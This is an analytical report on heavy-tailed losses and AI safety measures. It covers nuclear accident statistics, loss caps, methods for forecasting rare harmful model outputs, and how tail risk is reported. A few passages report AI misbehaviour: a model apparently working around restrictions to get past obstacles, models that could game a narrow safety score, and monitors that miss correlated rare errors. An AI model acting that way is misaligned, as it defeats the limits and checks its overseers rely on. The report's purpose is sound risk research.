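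Gaps in early reporting can't explain the heavier tail, because a disaster as large as Fukushima would have been noticed in the 1960s, but chance could. The next table gives the estimated number of losses above each threshold, based on the fitted power law for the later period and an exponential distribution matched to that period's median for the earlier one.

| Loss | Estimated number before 1980 | Estimated number after 1980 |
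|---|---|---|
| Above $20 million | 44 | 59 |
| Above $100 million | 36 | 24 |
| Above $1 billion | 3 | 7 |
| Above $10 billion | 0 | 2 |

The later period also had many more reactors. If it had, say, five times as many reactor-years, the rate of losses above $1 billion fell by more than half. Only the rate of losses above $10 billion rose, and that increase depends on about two accidents. If the later rate had applied all along, the chance of no loss that large before 1980 would still have been about two in three.

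Chernobyl was in the Soviet Union and Fukushima in Japan, so it's hard to see either disaster as a side effect of reforms that began after the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania. Wheatley and colleagues also chose 1980 as the dividing line partly because the data seemed to change there, so their p-value of 0.015 for the difference between the two periods overstates the evidence.

Over thirty-five years of safety improvements, nuclear accidents became rarer per reactor and typically cheaper, but losses above $10 billion still happened. The record is too short to show that the improvements made such losses more likely.

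Wheatley and colleagues also find that the four largest radiation releases on record are far larger than a power law fitted to the smaller ones would predict. They call such events "dragon kings" and suggest that beyond a certain point an accident becomes uncontrollable. The evidence is fairly good for radiation (a p-value of 0.04, though from only 15 events) and weaker for cost (around 0.1). *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) concludes that the largest nuclear accidents are dragon kings in both radiation and cost, but notes that its tests lose power when they include the top 20 events. If this is right, the worst accidents require an additional cause that ordinary ones lack, and preventing ordinary accidents may do little to address it.

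### Does preventing minor accidents prevent fatal ones?

People in workplace safety have argued about the same question for decades. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. People usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many safety managers concluded that preventing the accidents at the bottom would also reduce major injuries.

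Preventing minor accidents also prevents major ones if both have the same causes and luck decides how bad each one turns out. For example, a worker who slips on an oily floor may get up unhurt or break his neck, so cleaning the floor prevents both outcomes. But cleaning the floor doesn't prevent the worst accidents when they have a different cause, such as a gas leak. The ratio of minor to major accidents therefore isn't enough to show that reducing minor accidents will reduce major ones.

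BP's refineries are the standard counterexample. An explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. An independent panel concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates, which count accidents such as slips and falls, for evidence that it was controlling the risk of explosions and fires.

Waymo's crash data are the closest thing to a test of this question on AI. Human drivers have about 18 crashes with an injury for each one with a serious injury or death. For Waymo's cars the ratio is about 60 to one, but this is very uncertain because they had only three serious crashes. At the human ratio, they would have had around ten serious crashes.

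The reduction also varied by crash type. Injury crashes fell by 96% at intersections, but front-to-rear ones fell by only 48%. A safety manager who knew only the total number of minor crashes couldn't have predicted the number of serious ones, because minor and serious crashes involve different mixes of crash types. The manager would have overestimated the danger here, whereas the same kind of inference at Texas City underestimated it.

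Minor incidents can still be a useful warning. Curti and Migueis found that the number of a bank's past losses predicts very bad years, but that doesn't mean blocking small incidents prevents large ones.

For AI systems, Heinrich's reasoning seems most plausible when the same mistake can be trivial or disastrous depending on where it happens. An agent that misreads an instruction might delete a test file or a production database, so training it to read instructions more carefully should prevent both. His reasoning seems least plausible when the disaster requires an attacker, a fault shared by thousands of customers, or a capability that is never used in ordinary operation.

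### Why a measure might miss the largest losses

The simplest explanation is that developers tune safety measures to the failures they see most often. For example, a company might train a filter on 10,000 logged failures, only ten of them severe. If it judges the filter by the share of failures blocked, missing all ten severe ones lowers the score by only 0.1 percentage points.

Companies also have stronger incentives to prevent small losses than catastrophic ones. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that market forces add to the pressure from liability when accidents are small or hurt a company's own customers, but put much less pressure on companies to prevent catastrophes that hurt outsiders. One reason is that a company can't lose more than it owns.

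Suppose a company worth $1 billion has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a $50 billion loss. A safeguard that halves this chance is worth $2.5 million a year to society but only $50,000 to the company. If the safeguard costs $100,000, a company that considers only its own losses won't buy it. Trout has an interest in this argument because he works for a company that insures AI risks and he proposes compulsory insurance focused on catastrophes, but the logic doesn't depend on that interest.

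This mechanism is convincing in theory but fits the case histories less well. The reforms after Three Mile Island responded to one of the most serious accidents in the industry's history, so operators hardly tuned them to frequent failures. Waymo's cars avoid serious crashes even better than minor ones. Texas City fits best, because BP tracked frequent injuries while missing the risk of a rare explosion.

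Correlated errors are a subtler possibility. Hatmi (2026), in *The Flattening*, models a company in which employees increasingly rely on the same AI system. Each employee makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes happen together. If there are n decisions in a quarter, each with an error probability p, and the average correlation between errors is ρ, then

variance of the number of errors = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

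With 1,000 decisions, a 10% error rate and no correlation between errors, the company makes an average of 100 errors a quarter, with a standard deviation of about 9. If AI lowers the error rate to 6.2% but raises the correlation to 0.02, the average falls to 62 and the standard deviation rises to 35. The company then makes fewer errors in most quarters, but in the worst quarter out of 100, the number rises from about 122 to about 143.

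In Hatmi's simulation of 200 employees, average errors fell by 38% while worst-case quarterly losses rose by 56%. Hatmi, who entered the essay for a prize as a student, calls this "a stress test, not a forecast". Much of the result comes from an assumption that the AI becomes least reliable in the same 8% of quarters in which an outside shock hits the company. That could happen, but we can't learn from the simulation how often it does.

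There is better evidence that people defer to AI. Hatmi cites a preprint in which 79.8% of participants followed an AI's recommendation even when it was wrong. In an experiment with 758 consultants, quality rose by 40% on tasks that suited the AI and fell by 19 percentage points on tasks that didn't. Both findings count against human oversight as a safeguard, because a reviewer who agrees with the AI on difficult cases adds little protection where it is most needed.

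The same problem arises when one AI system monitors another. In a hypothetical case, a monitor catches 95% of an agent's routine mistakes but only 40% of the rare, expensive ones, because both systems misunderstand the same unusual situations. A company that measured only the overall catch rate would miss this difference.

The bank data give this idea mixed support. Losses from system failures and outside fraud rose with AI investment, as one would expect if banks relied on shared systems. But these extra losses seemed to fade after about a year, whereas in Hatmi's model the share of employees who follow the AI rises from 69% to 80% over five years. The banks may have learned to control their systems, or specialist prediction models may be a poor guide to what happens when a whole workforce uses an AI assistant.

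Finally, people may use a system for riskier things once it seems safe. If an AI agent makes a tenth as many mistakes, its owner might let it make payments without approval, and each mistake could then cost a hundred times more. Anthropic's report is consistent with this, since people gave the most autonomy to its best-behaved model. But they may have done so because the model was more capable, regardless of its safety record.

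More use alone is unlikely to cancel a large improvement. When a measure cuts the rate of incidents by a share r, use has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − r) to restore the old total. If driverless cars like Waymo's replaced human drivers completely, total mileage would have to grow more than fivefold before injury crashes returned to their old level, and about twentyfold before serious ones did. Waymo greatly understates this margin when it suggests that overall mileage would have to rise by more than 80% to wipe out the benefit.

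Riskier use is more worrying because it can quickly make the worst losses much larger. For example, giving an agent access to a company's main bank account takes a moment and can raise the largest possible loss a thousandfold.

### Measures that cap the loss

Some safety measures limit the loss from a single incident but do little or nothing to reduce the number of incidents. For example, a company can give an agent permission to read a database but not to delete it, block payments above $10,000, or release a new model to 1% of its customers first.

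When losses have a heavy tail, such limits can be surprisingly valuable. The table uses the Pareto distribution from the start of the report, with a median loss of $100,000 and α = 1.25, and assumes each cap always works.

| Measure | Share of incidents affected | Share of incidents prevented | Reduction in expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents the smallest 90% of incidents | 90% | 90% | 37% |
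| Caps every loss at $10 million | 0.16% | 0% | 22% |
| Caps every loss at $1 million | 2.8% | 0% | 39% |
| Caps every loss at $100,000 | 50% | 0% | 70% |

The $1 million cap removes slightly more expected harm than a filter that stops nine out of ten incidents, even though the cap affects fewer than 3% of incidents and prevents none. A chart of incident counts would show a 90% drop from the filter and no change from the cap. The case for caps depends strongly on how heavy the tail is. If losses followed an exponential distribution with the same median, the $1 million cap would remove only about 0.1% of the expected loss.

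If α is 1 or below, preventing 90% of incidents at random still leaves an infinite mean loss per incident, while any cap on losses makes the mean finite. Even a high cap helps when the tail is that heavy. With Wheatley and colleagues' α of 0.55, a measure that reduced the maximum possible nuclear loss by 90% would lower the average loss by roughly 65%.

A reactor's location can cap the loss from an accident. Wheatley and colleagues point out that New York and Zurich are both rather close to nuclear plants, and that losing a city like that could cost tens of trillions of dollars. A reactor far from any city might be just as likely to melt down, but the accident could damage much less property. The equivalent for AI is to deny an agent access to the systems where a mistake would cost the most.

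A cap on losses might stop a failure before the damage becomes large. McLemore and Mihov mention the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost hundreds of millions of dollars within an hour in 2012 because of a fault in an automated trading algorithm. If the losses had come to $300 million and built up evenly, a rule that stopped all trading after a $10 million loss would have taken effect within two minutes. Such a rule works even if no supervisor understands the fault, which is a big advantage over human oversight when the system is fast.

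McLemore and Mihov also describe a cap on a bank's size. After employees at Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from increasing its total assets beyond their 2017 level until it fixed its controls. The cap lasted until June 2025. It came after the harm, and it didn't limit the cost of any one failure. They don't estimate its effect on losses.

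A staged release limits how many customers are exposed to a new model at first. Suppose a fault in the model would cost each of 10 million customers $100, for a total of $1 billion. If the developer starts with 1% of customers and discovers the fault during that stage, the loss is $10 million. If the fault appears only under unusual conditions that first occur six months later, when all the customers have the model, the staged release doesn't reduce the loss.

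A spending limit restricts what an agent can pay out, but not the losses from data it leaks or bad advice it gives. Limits on individual agents also do little against a fault that many agents share. To contain such a fault, a provider needs a cap on total losses, such as a switch that suspends a model for all customers when losses rise too quickly. But suspending a model that hospitals or payment systems depend on could itself cause large losses.

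A capable agent may also find a way around its limits. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview sometimes took concerning actions to get past obstacles, and that its skill in software engineering and cybersecurity made it better at working around restrictions. A cap is therefore much more reliable when a separate system enforces it, such as a bank that refuses the payment, than when the agent is told to stay within it.

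A company may also remove its caps. They make agents less useful, and after a long period without a large loss, the caps seem unnecessary, even though they may be the reason no large loss occurred.

An insurance limit caps what the insurer pays, not the harm itself. If a policy pays at most $50 million, victims or taxpayers bear the rest of any larger loss. Insurance can reduce harm only indirectly, for instance if the insurer requires technical limits before it offers cover.

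No study seems to have measured how limits on permissions, spending or scale affect real losses from AI. The argument for them rests on arithmetic and on how the limits work. This reasoning is more reliable for limits than for filters, because a payment limit that a bank enforces prevents larger payments, while a filter's effect on rare failures is unknown until someone tests it.

### Which measures reach the tail?

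The answer depends on the type of measure. In this table, large losses are those above $10 million.

| Type of measure | Small and frequent losses | Large losses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters and training against common errors | Probably a large reduction | Probably a smaller reduction, and possibly an increase if people then use the system for riskier tasks | Mostly theoretical |
| Human review of an AI's decisions | Probably a reduction | Unclear, and weak where people defer to the AI or it acts too quickly | Experiments on deference and descriptive incident records |
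| Strong risk management across the company | Probably a reduction | Probably a reduction | One study with 17 banks |
| Several independent AI systems, or human judgement before seeing the AI's answer | Little change, or more errors where people are less accurate than the AI | Probably a moderate reduction | One simulation, in which using several vendors cut worst-case losses by about 15% |
| Enforced limits on permissions, spending or scale | Little change | A large reduction in the losses they cover, and a smaller one for faults that affect many customers at once | Arithmetic, with no measurements on AI |

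The claim that safety measures generally reduce small losses but not catastrophic ones is not well supported. The evidence from nuclear power, its most famous example, doesn't show that safety measures made losses above $10 billion more likely, and the evidence from driverless cars shows that an AI system can reduce severe harm more than minor harm.

Filters, training and routine human review could plausibly reduce small losses without reducing catastrophic ones. Companies can evaluate these measures most easily by counting incidents, but for these measures a 90% fall in incidents is weak evidence of any particular fall in losses above $10 million. A company worried about such losses should probably start by limiting what its AI systems can reach, then use filters and reviewers to deal with the remaining incidents.

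## Can tail risk be measured before large incidents happen?

Measuring a tail by waiting for losses is slow. If AI caused a loss above $10 billion once every 20 years on average, the chance of seeing none in the first 20 years would be 37%. Collecting 50 such losses, the rule-of-thumb minimum for a reliable estimate of α, would take about 1,000 years. Even a smaller loss may take years to reach a database, and by then the developer has probably replaced the model that caused it.

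Without data on large incidents, researchers can either test a system for rare bad behaviour and extrapolate from the results, or imagine large losses and estimate how likely and how costly each would be. Tests can give useful forecasts of how often a model misbehaves, but estimates of what the misbehaviour would cost still depend mostly on judgement.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

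A developer might test a model on 1,000 queries and then deploy it to answer billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose a way to use small tests to forecast rare behaviors at the scale of deployment. Most of them work at Anthropic, and they tested the company's Claude models.

Jones and colleagues use the fact that a language model can answer the same query differently each time. A query that gets a safe answer in a test might get a harmful one in 0.1% of attempts. They call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability, p. It shows how close the model is to failing, even when the test contains no failures.

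They convert each probability into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a riskier query. Extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above t is close to a straight line when t is high:

ln P(ψ > t) ≈ a × t + b

where a is negative. This amounts to assuming that the scores have a shape parameter ξ of zero. The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extends the line. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, the line implies a power law:

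−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−s), with s = −1/a and c = e^(b/a)

For example, suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has one above 0.1%. The logarithm of the probability then shrinks by a quarter with each tenfold increase in n. (The real method uses ten points instead of two.)

| One query in | Has an elicitation probability above | Source |
|---|---|---|
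| 100 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1 million | 5.4% | Forecast |
| 1 billion | 29% | Forecast |

A developer who saw only safe answers in the test would learn from the forecast that a large deployment probably includes queries that often produce harmful answers. But the forecast is sensitive to the highest scores. If the one-in-1,000 probability were 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the one-in-100,000 forecast would rise from 2.1% to 5.9%.

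To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the results for much larger sets, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. The comparison method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

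| Forecast | Average error | Error with a bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the deployment queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries with an elicitation probability above a fixed level | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Fitting the tail separately clearly helps, but the average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The method underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve, so it erred on the cautious side more often than the bell curve did.

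These results mostly concern the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the deployments had at most 10,000 queries.

None of the experiments extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far. The experiments also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, whereas real attackers change their queries when the old ones fail.

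### Measuring the probabilities more cheaply

Sampling enough answers to measure a tiny elicitation probability is expensive. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost by altering the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often. They then weight each harmful answer by

probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

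If the alteration makes an answer 1,000 times more likely, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of an answer. In the researchers' tests, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for similar accuracy. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside researchers can't use it on most commercial models.

Their experiments also show how misleading it can be to test only one answer per query. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When it gave 10,000 answers per request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once.

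Paraphrasing a request can also change the probability of a harmful answer, even when the paraphrase isn't designed to defeat the safeguards. For one request to the model Phi-4, such a paraphrase raised the estimated probability from five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A benchmark with one wording per request could therefore miss most of the risk.

Angell and colleagues also used 30% of 7,725 paraphrased requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and report that the predictions were accurate. But the requests consisted of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals, split at random, so nearly every original had paraphrases in both groups. The result is therefore good evidence that the method works for new wordings of familiar requests, but poor evidence that it works for new kinds of request.

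### Why a forecast goes wrong

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analyse the errors in Jones and colleagues' method. For the highest score in a deployment, they show that

forecast − actual score = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term + remainder

The rank term is noise from the small test. The method treats the highest of 1,000 test scores as a one-in-1,001 score, but it might be a one-in-300 or a one-in-5,000 score. When the method uses ten scores and assigns these probabilities in the usual way, the forecast is too high on average. The noise has the same distribution for every model, apart from its scale.

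The curvature term arises when the tail of the scores isn't straight. If it is heavier than exponential, the forecast is too low, and if it is lighter, the forecast is too high. (The remainder is small for some tails, but for a Pareto tail it can be as large as the rank term.)

The occupancy term is the most worrying for safety. It appears when the deployment includes a rare and dangerous kind of input that happens to be missing from the test. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a chatbot comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none of these, while a deployment with ten billion would contain about 100. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts, so the forecast can be far too low.

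Schwarzer and Niekum also found underestimates when they used prompts marked as toxic from a collection of real chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a model's answer began with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

### Training a model to fail predictably

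If a model's scores on common inputs contain no information about its scores on rare ones, a better forecasting formula won't help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

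A model can also become more predictable by becoming worse. In one run without protection against this, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore ignores any training signal that would raise a risk score.

They tested it in two settings. In a password game, a small language model has to keep a password secret from users trying to extract it. An algorithm that searches for especially effective attacks produces 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts usually contains none of these, while a deployment set of 891 usually contains at least one.

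The other setting is a simple grid in which an agent has to reach a goal. Most layouts have no traps, but about 0.15% have many. The test sets have 96 layouts and the deployment sets have 1,920. The risk score is how much worse the agent does than it would on the best possible route.

The table shows the factor by which the squared forecast error fell on new passwords and layouts. Calibration means correcting the forecast with a formula fitted to past errors.

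| Method | Password game | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration alone | Below 6 | 6 |
| Ordinary training to reduce risk | Below 6 | 15 |
| Ordinary training plus calibration | Below 6 | 26 |
| Training for predictable failures | About 60 | 14 |
| Training for predictable failures plus calibration | About 75 | 52 |

The advantage is large in the password game, although a 60-fold reduction in squared error means the error itself fell by a factor of less than eight. On the grid, the new training did better than ordinary training only after calibration was added to both.

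Predictability improved without a loss of safety. In the password game, the highest probability of a leak fell by about 40 orders of magnitude, roughly as much as with ordinary safety training. On the grid, the agent's worst result improved by a factor of 3.5, compared with 2.6 for ordinary training.

A model can also learn to get a good score without behaving well. The password score covers only the first word of the answer, so the model could have learned to leak the password later in the answer. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer answers from each version of a larger model. The original version leaked the password in 388 of its answers, and the trained version leaked it in none.

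Still, they built both settings to include a known kind of rare failure, and the training needs examples of that failure. On the real toxic prompts, a gentler version of the method reduced the squared error by a factor of only 3.2. They trained models with at most eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A kind of attack that appears in neither the training nor the test would go undetected.

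A safety measure that lowers every risk score by the same factor makes a model safer but doesn't change the shape of its tail, so a forecast that was too low before the measure may still be too low afterwards.

### A rate of bad behaviour is not a loss

These methods estimate how often a model behaves badly, while a loss distribution describes the size of the resulting losses. A harmful answer that costs nothing in a test could cost $100 or $100 million after deployment.

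*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) scales up a test result in the simplest way, by multiplying the failure probability by the number of queries. At one failure per million queries, the expected number of failures in a billion queries is 1,000. That number is the same whether each failure costs $1,000 or one of them costs $1 billion. It does depend on whether "failure" means only harmful answers or also includes every answer that should have been a refusal.

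Most safety benchmarks don't measure severity. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them. Only 36 distinguish between levels of harm, and only 14 of those have a principled basis for their levels, such as prior research or an industry standard. In 79% of the benchmarks, the main or only result is the share of answers that pass or fail.

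The review also found that 81% of the benchmarks test only for known risks with fixed triggers, such as a list of existing attacks, so they are likely to miss the rare kinds of input that make forecasts too low. Yu and colleagues suggest weighting each failure rate by how common that kind of request is in real use. This would better estimate how often failures happen, but someone would still have to estimate their cost.

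### Borrowing a loss distribution

One way to manage without loss data is to borrow a distribution from a similar process without AI and give it a heavier tail, as *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* does for warehouse robots. The formula is:

P(X ≤ x) = (1 − ε) × F_old(x) + ε × F_extreme(x)

F_old is the borrowed distribution, ε is the chance of an extreme failure, and F_extreme is a heavy-tailed distribution such as the generalised Pareto.

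Suppose malfunctions of older warehouse robots cause exponential losses with a mean of $20,000. Experts think that 2% of the AI robots' malfunctions will be extreme, with losses that follow a generalised Pareto distribution with a scale of $100,000. They can't agree on ξ. For a loss of $10 million, the older distribution contributes practically nothing, so

P(X > $10m) ≈ 0.02 × (1 + 100ξ)^(−1/ξ)

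The table shows what follows from four values of ξ.

| ξ | 99th percentile | Mean loss | Chance that a malfunction costs over $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $116,000 | $22,100 | 1 in 204 million |
| 0.5 | $121,000 | $23,600 | 1 in 130,000 |
| 0.8 | $127,000 | $29,600 | 1 in 12,000 |
| 1.1 | $134,000 | Infinite | 1 in 3,600 |

The 99th percentile barely changes, so observing a few hundred malfunctions would hardly help the experts settle their disagreement. But the chance of a loss above $10 million changes by a factor of more than 50,000, whereas doubling ε would only double that chance.

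The analyst could also borrow ξ from estimates for financial losses from cyber incidents. These range from about 0.87 to 1.56, which would put the chance between 1 in 8,600 and 1 in 1,300. That is a much narrower range, but it is reliable only to the extent that losses from warehouse robots have a similar tail to losses from cyber incidents.

In the paper's example, Perrier simulates a delivery business that uses AI to forecast demand, pick goods and deliver them. Using AI for all three lowers the 95th percentile of total cost from 42.8 to 30.6 units, but raises the expected shortfall, the average cost in the worst 5% of cases, from 50.5 to 63.1. A company that looked only at the 95th percentile would wrongly conclude that AI had reduced its tail risk.

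In the simulation, AI reduces ordinary losses and increases extreme ones because Perrier assumed that it would usually perform better and occasionally fail badly. The result is therefore not evidence that real AI has this effect. In a second version, which models failures as steps between working and broken states, using AI everywhere raises the 95th percentile from 91 to 167, so even the direction of the effect on the 95th percentile depends on the choice of model.

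### Written scenarios and underwriters' estimates

Borrowed distributions work only for losses that someone has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that the main difficulty with catastrophic AI risk comes before estimation, because analysts can't assign a probability to an event nobody has imagined. They sort events into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined. They propose writing detailed scenarios to keep moving events out of the last group, and having insurance underwriters put numbers on each scenario.

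Their model is an exercise used in US terrorism insurance. The government describes an attack that has never happened, in this case a car bomb that spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta. It specifies the street corner, the time and the wind, and insurers estimate what they would have to pay.

For AI, the process would work as follows:

1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit or a government body, writes a detailed scenario.
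2. A separate group of underwriters estimates its probability over a given period and the loss if it happens.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates as real incidents occur.
4. The agency combines the estimates into an overall estimate of the risk.
5. It publishes the scenario and the revised estimate.
6. It writes another scenario, and the process repeats.

The results are inputs to a model in which catastrophes occur at random and each causes a sudden loss. In the simplest version, the expected annual loss is the sum of each scenario's probability per year times its loss. The next table uses invented figures.

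| Scenario | Chance per year | Loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fault in a shared model stops thousands of companies' agents | 1 in 200 | $2 billion | $10 million |
| An AI-assisted attack shuts down a regional power grid | 1 in 1,000 | $20 billion | $20 million |
| AI agents disrupt a country's payment systems for weeks | 1 in 5,000 | $200 billion | $40 million |
| All | | | $70 million |

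These estimates also give a rough exceedance curve, on which the chance of a loss above $10 billion is about 1 in 830 per year. But if nobody had thought of the payment scenario, the expected loss would be $30 million instead of $70 million. If the underwriters gave that scenario a chance of 1 in 500, the expected loss would be $430 million.

Carpenter and colleagues think that detailed scenarios could reduce excessive pessimism as well as complacency, since a vaguely feared event may seem less likely once someone has to spell out every step. They recommend keeping the scenario writers and the underwriters independent of each other. They concede that some events will remain unimagined, so the process can't remove the deepest uncertainty.

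The insurance exercise is a better precedent for estimating losses than for estimating probabilities. Insurers are asked what the Atlanta bomb would cost them, which they can work out from the buildings and workers they cover, but not how likely it is. The chance of a bomb on that exact corner is close to zero, so a useful probability estimate has to cover all similar attacks, and underwriters may disagree about which attacks are similar.

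### Expert judgement in statistical form?

One objection is that a formula doesn't turn a guess into a measurement. An expert who believes that AI failures can be catastrophic will choose a high ξ, and the loss model will then produce catastrophic losses. This objection applies to ξ in the borrowed distribution and to nearly every probability in the scenario table. It applies much less to tests, which are at least based on the AI model's observed behaviour.

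The reply is that people who decide whether to deploy or insure an AI system make such assumptions anyway, and that others can check and revise them only if they are explicit. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, 2025) point out that an AI model's capability scores can inform a risk estimate but can't replace one. They recommend using experts whose probability estimates have proved accurate, stating the uncertainty and updating the risk model as evidence arrives.

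The usefulness of this reply depends on how quickly evidence can correct each assumption. In the warehouse example, 1,000 malfunctions should include about 20 extreme ones, which is enough to tell whether ε is nearer 2% or 5%. Estimating ξ takes much longer, because reducing its standard error to 0.15 would require about 100 extreme losses, or 5,000 malfunctions, even if it were always clear which losses were extreme.

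Evidence also corrects optimistic and pessimistic assumptions about ξ at different speeds. If ξ were 0.2, the chance of a loss above $10 million among 1,000 malfunctions would be only about 1 in 200,000, so a single such loss would practically rule that value out. If ξ were 0.8, the chance would be 8%, so seeing no such loss would hardly count against that value. People can therefore keep an overly optimistic assumption until the first disaster, or an overly pessimistic one through many years without one.

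Multiplying a test result by a scenario estimate combines their errors. Suppose a test suggests one failure per ten million tasks, and experts think that one failure in 2,000 would cost more than $10 million. With ten billion tasks a year, that gives one loss above $10 million every two years. If the test forecast is off by a factor of 20, the true figure could be anywhere from one every 40 years to ten a year. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of at least one harmful output were off by about that much on average, and the experts' estimate could easily be off by more.

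The objection is therefore right about any single estimate of the tail, but an explicit model can still show which decisions depend on that estimate. Suppose the warehouse's owner can cap the loss from any malfunction at $1 million. The mean loss is then between $22,000 and $25,000 for all four values of ξ, whereas without the cap it ranges from $22,000 to infinity. The owner can decide whether the cap is worth its cost without first settling which value of ξ is right.

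## How should the tail of AI losses be reported?

Insurers, customers and regulators rarely see a company's loss data, so they depend on the few figures the company reports. When losses are heavy-tailed, the choice of figure matters a lot, because some common figures can stay the same while the chance of a $1 billion loss grows a hundredfold.

### Four ways to summarise a tail

Value at risk (VaR) is a quantile of the total loss over a fixed period, usually a year. If a company's 99% VaR is $10 million, it loses more than that in 1% of years. Expected shortfall is the average loss in those worst years:

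ES = E[L | L ≥ VaR]

A return level is the loss that a company exceeds on average once in a given number of years, so the 100-year return level is practically the same as the 99% VaR. An exceedance curve plots the exceedance rate against the size of the loss, usually on logarithmic scales.

Suppose four companies each have a 1% chance per year of losing more than $10 million, and their losses above that amount follow power laws.

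| Tail index α | 99% VaR | 99% expected shortfall | 1,000-year return level | Chance per year of losing over $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10m | $20m | $32m | 1 in 1 million |
| 1.25 | $10m | $50m | $63m | 1 in 32,000 |
| 1.1 | $10m | $110m | $81m | 1 in 16,000 |
| 0.9 | $10m | Infinite | $129m | 1 in 6,300 |

VaR is the same for all four companies. Expected shortfall differs between them, but it is extremely sensitive to α when α is close to 1. An analyst who knew only that α was between 0.9 and 1.1, which would be remarkably precise for AI losses, couldn't tell whether the expected shortfall was $110 million or infinite.

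Software will print a finite expected shortfall even when the true one is infinite. With α = 0.8, simulating ten times as many years typically raises the printed figure by almost 80%. A company could therefore lower its reported risk by running a shorter simulation.

Return levels stay finite but are easy to misread. A company has about a 10% chance of exceeding its 100-year loss within the next ten years. Years are also an awkward unit for AI, since developers replace models within months and thousands of copies run at once. A loss that occurs once in 100 million tasks is easier to interpret.

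The exceedance curve is the best of the four as a main result. It doesn't need a finite mean, and readers can find the rate for whatever loss concerns them. But a smooth line that continues past the largest recorded loss hides where the data end, so the line should stop there or be drawn in a different style beyond that point. A curve for single incidents can also hide a year in which many medium-sized losses add up to a large total, so the report should state whether the curve shows single incidents or yearly totals.

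### A value at risk that excludes catastrophes

*An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (Enríquez, 2025) proposes a VaR for AI systems. In its main example, attackers poison the data of a selection system so that it favours men over women. Every input has a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. There are one to ten attempted attacks a year. A successful one costs $1,000 to $8,000 in lost productivity and, in most cases, another $4,000 to $14,000 in fines and judgments.

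The average annual loss across 1,000 simulated years is $55,884, but no simulated year can cost more than 10 × ($8,000 + $14,000) = $220,000. Elsewhere in the paper, an illustrative record of data-poisoning losses includes a breach that cost $318,000.

Enríquez then removes the lowest and highest tenth of the simulated years, because he considers the distribution unstable there. He calls the 95th percentile of the remaining years, $81,589, the "worst annual loss". This is only about the 86th percentile of all the simulated years, so about one year in seven had a larger loss.

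Even with better inputs, the truncation would hide the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose the system also had a one-in-1,000 chance per year of causing a $100 million loss. Its expected annual loss would nearly triple, from about $56,000 to $156,000, but the reported VaR would barely change.

Enríquez calls his examples very basic, and he is right that companies too often manage AI risk with checklists and colour-coded charts instead of numbers. But a company that used his method could report a low VaR for a system that might bankrupt it. The company would do better to model fines and other losses with heavy-tailed distributions, keep all the simulated years and publish the exceedance curve.

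### When to give no tail figure

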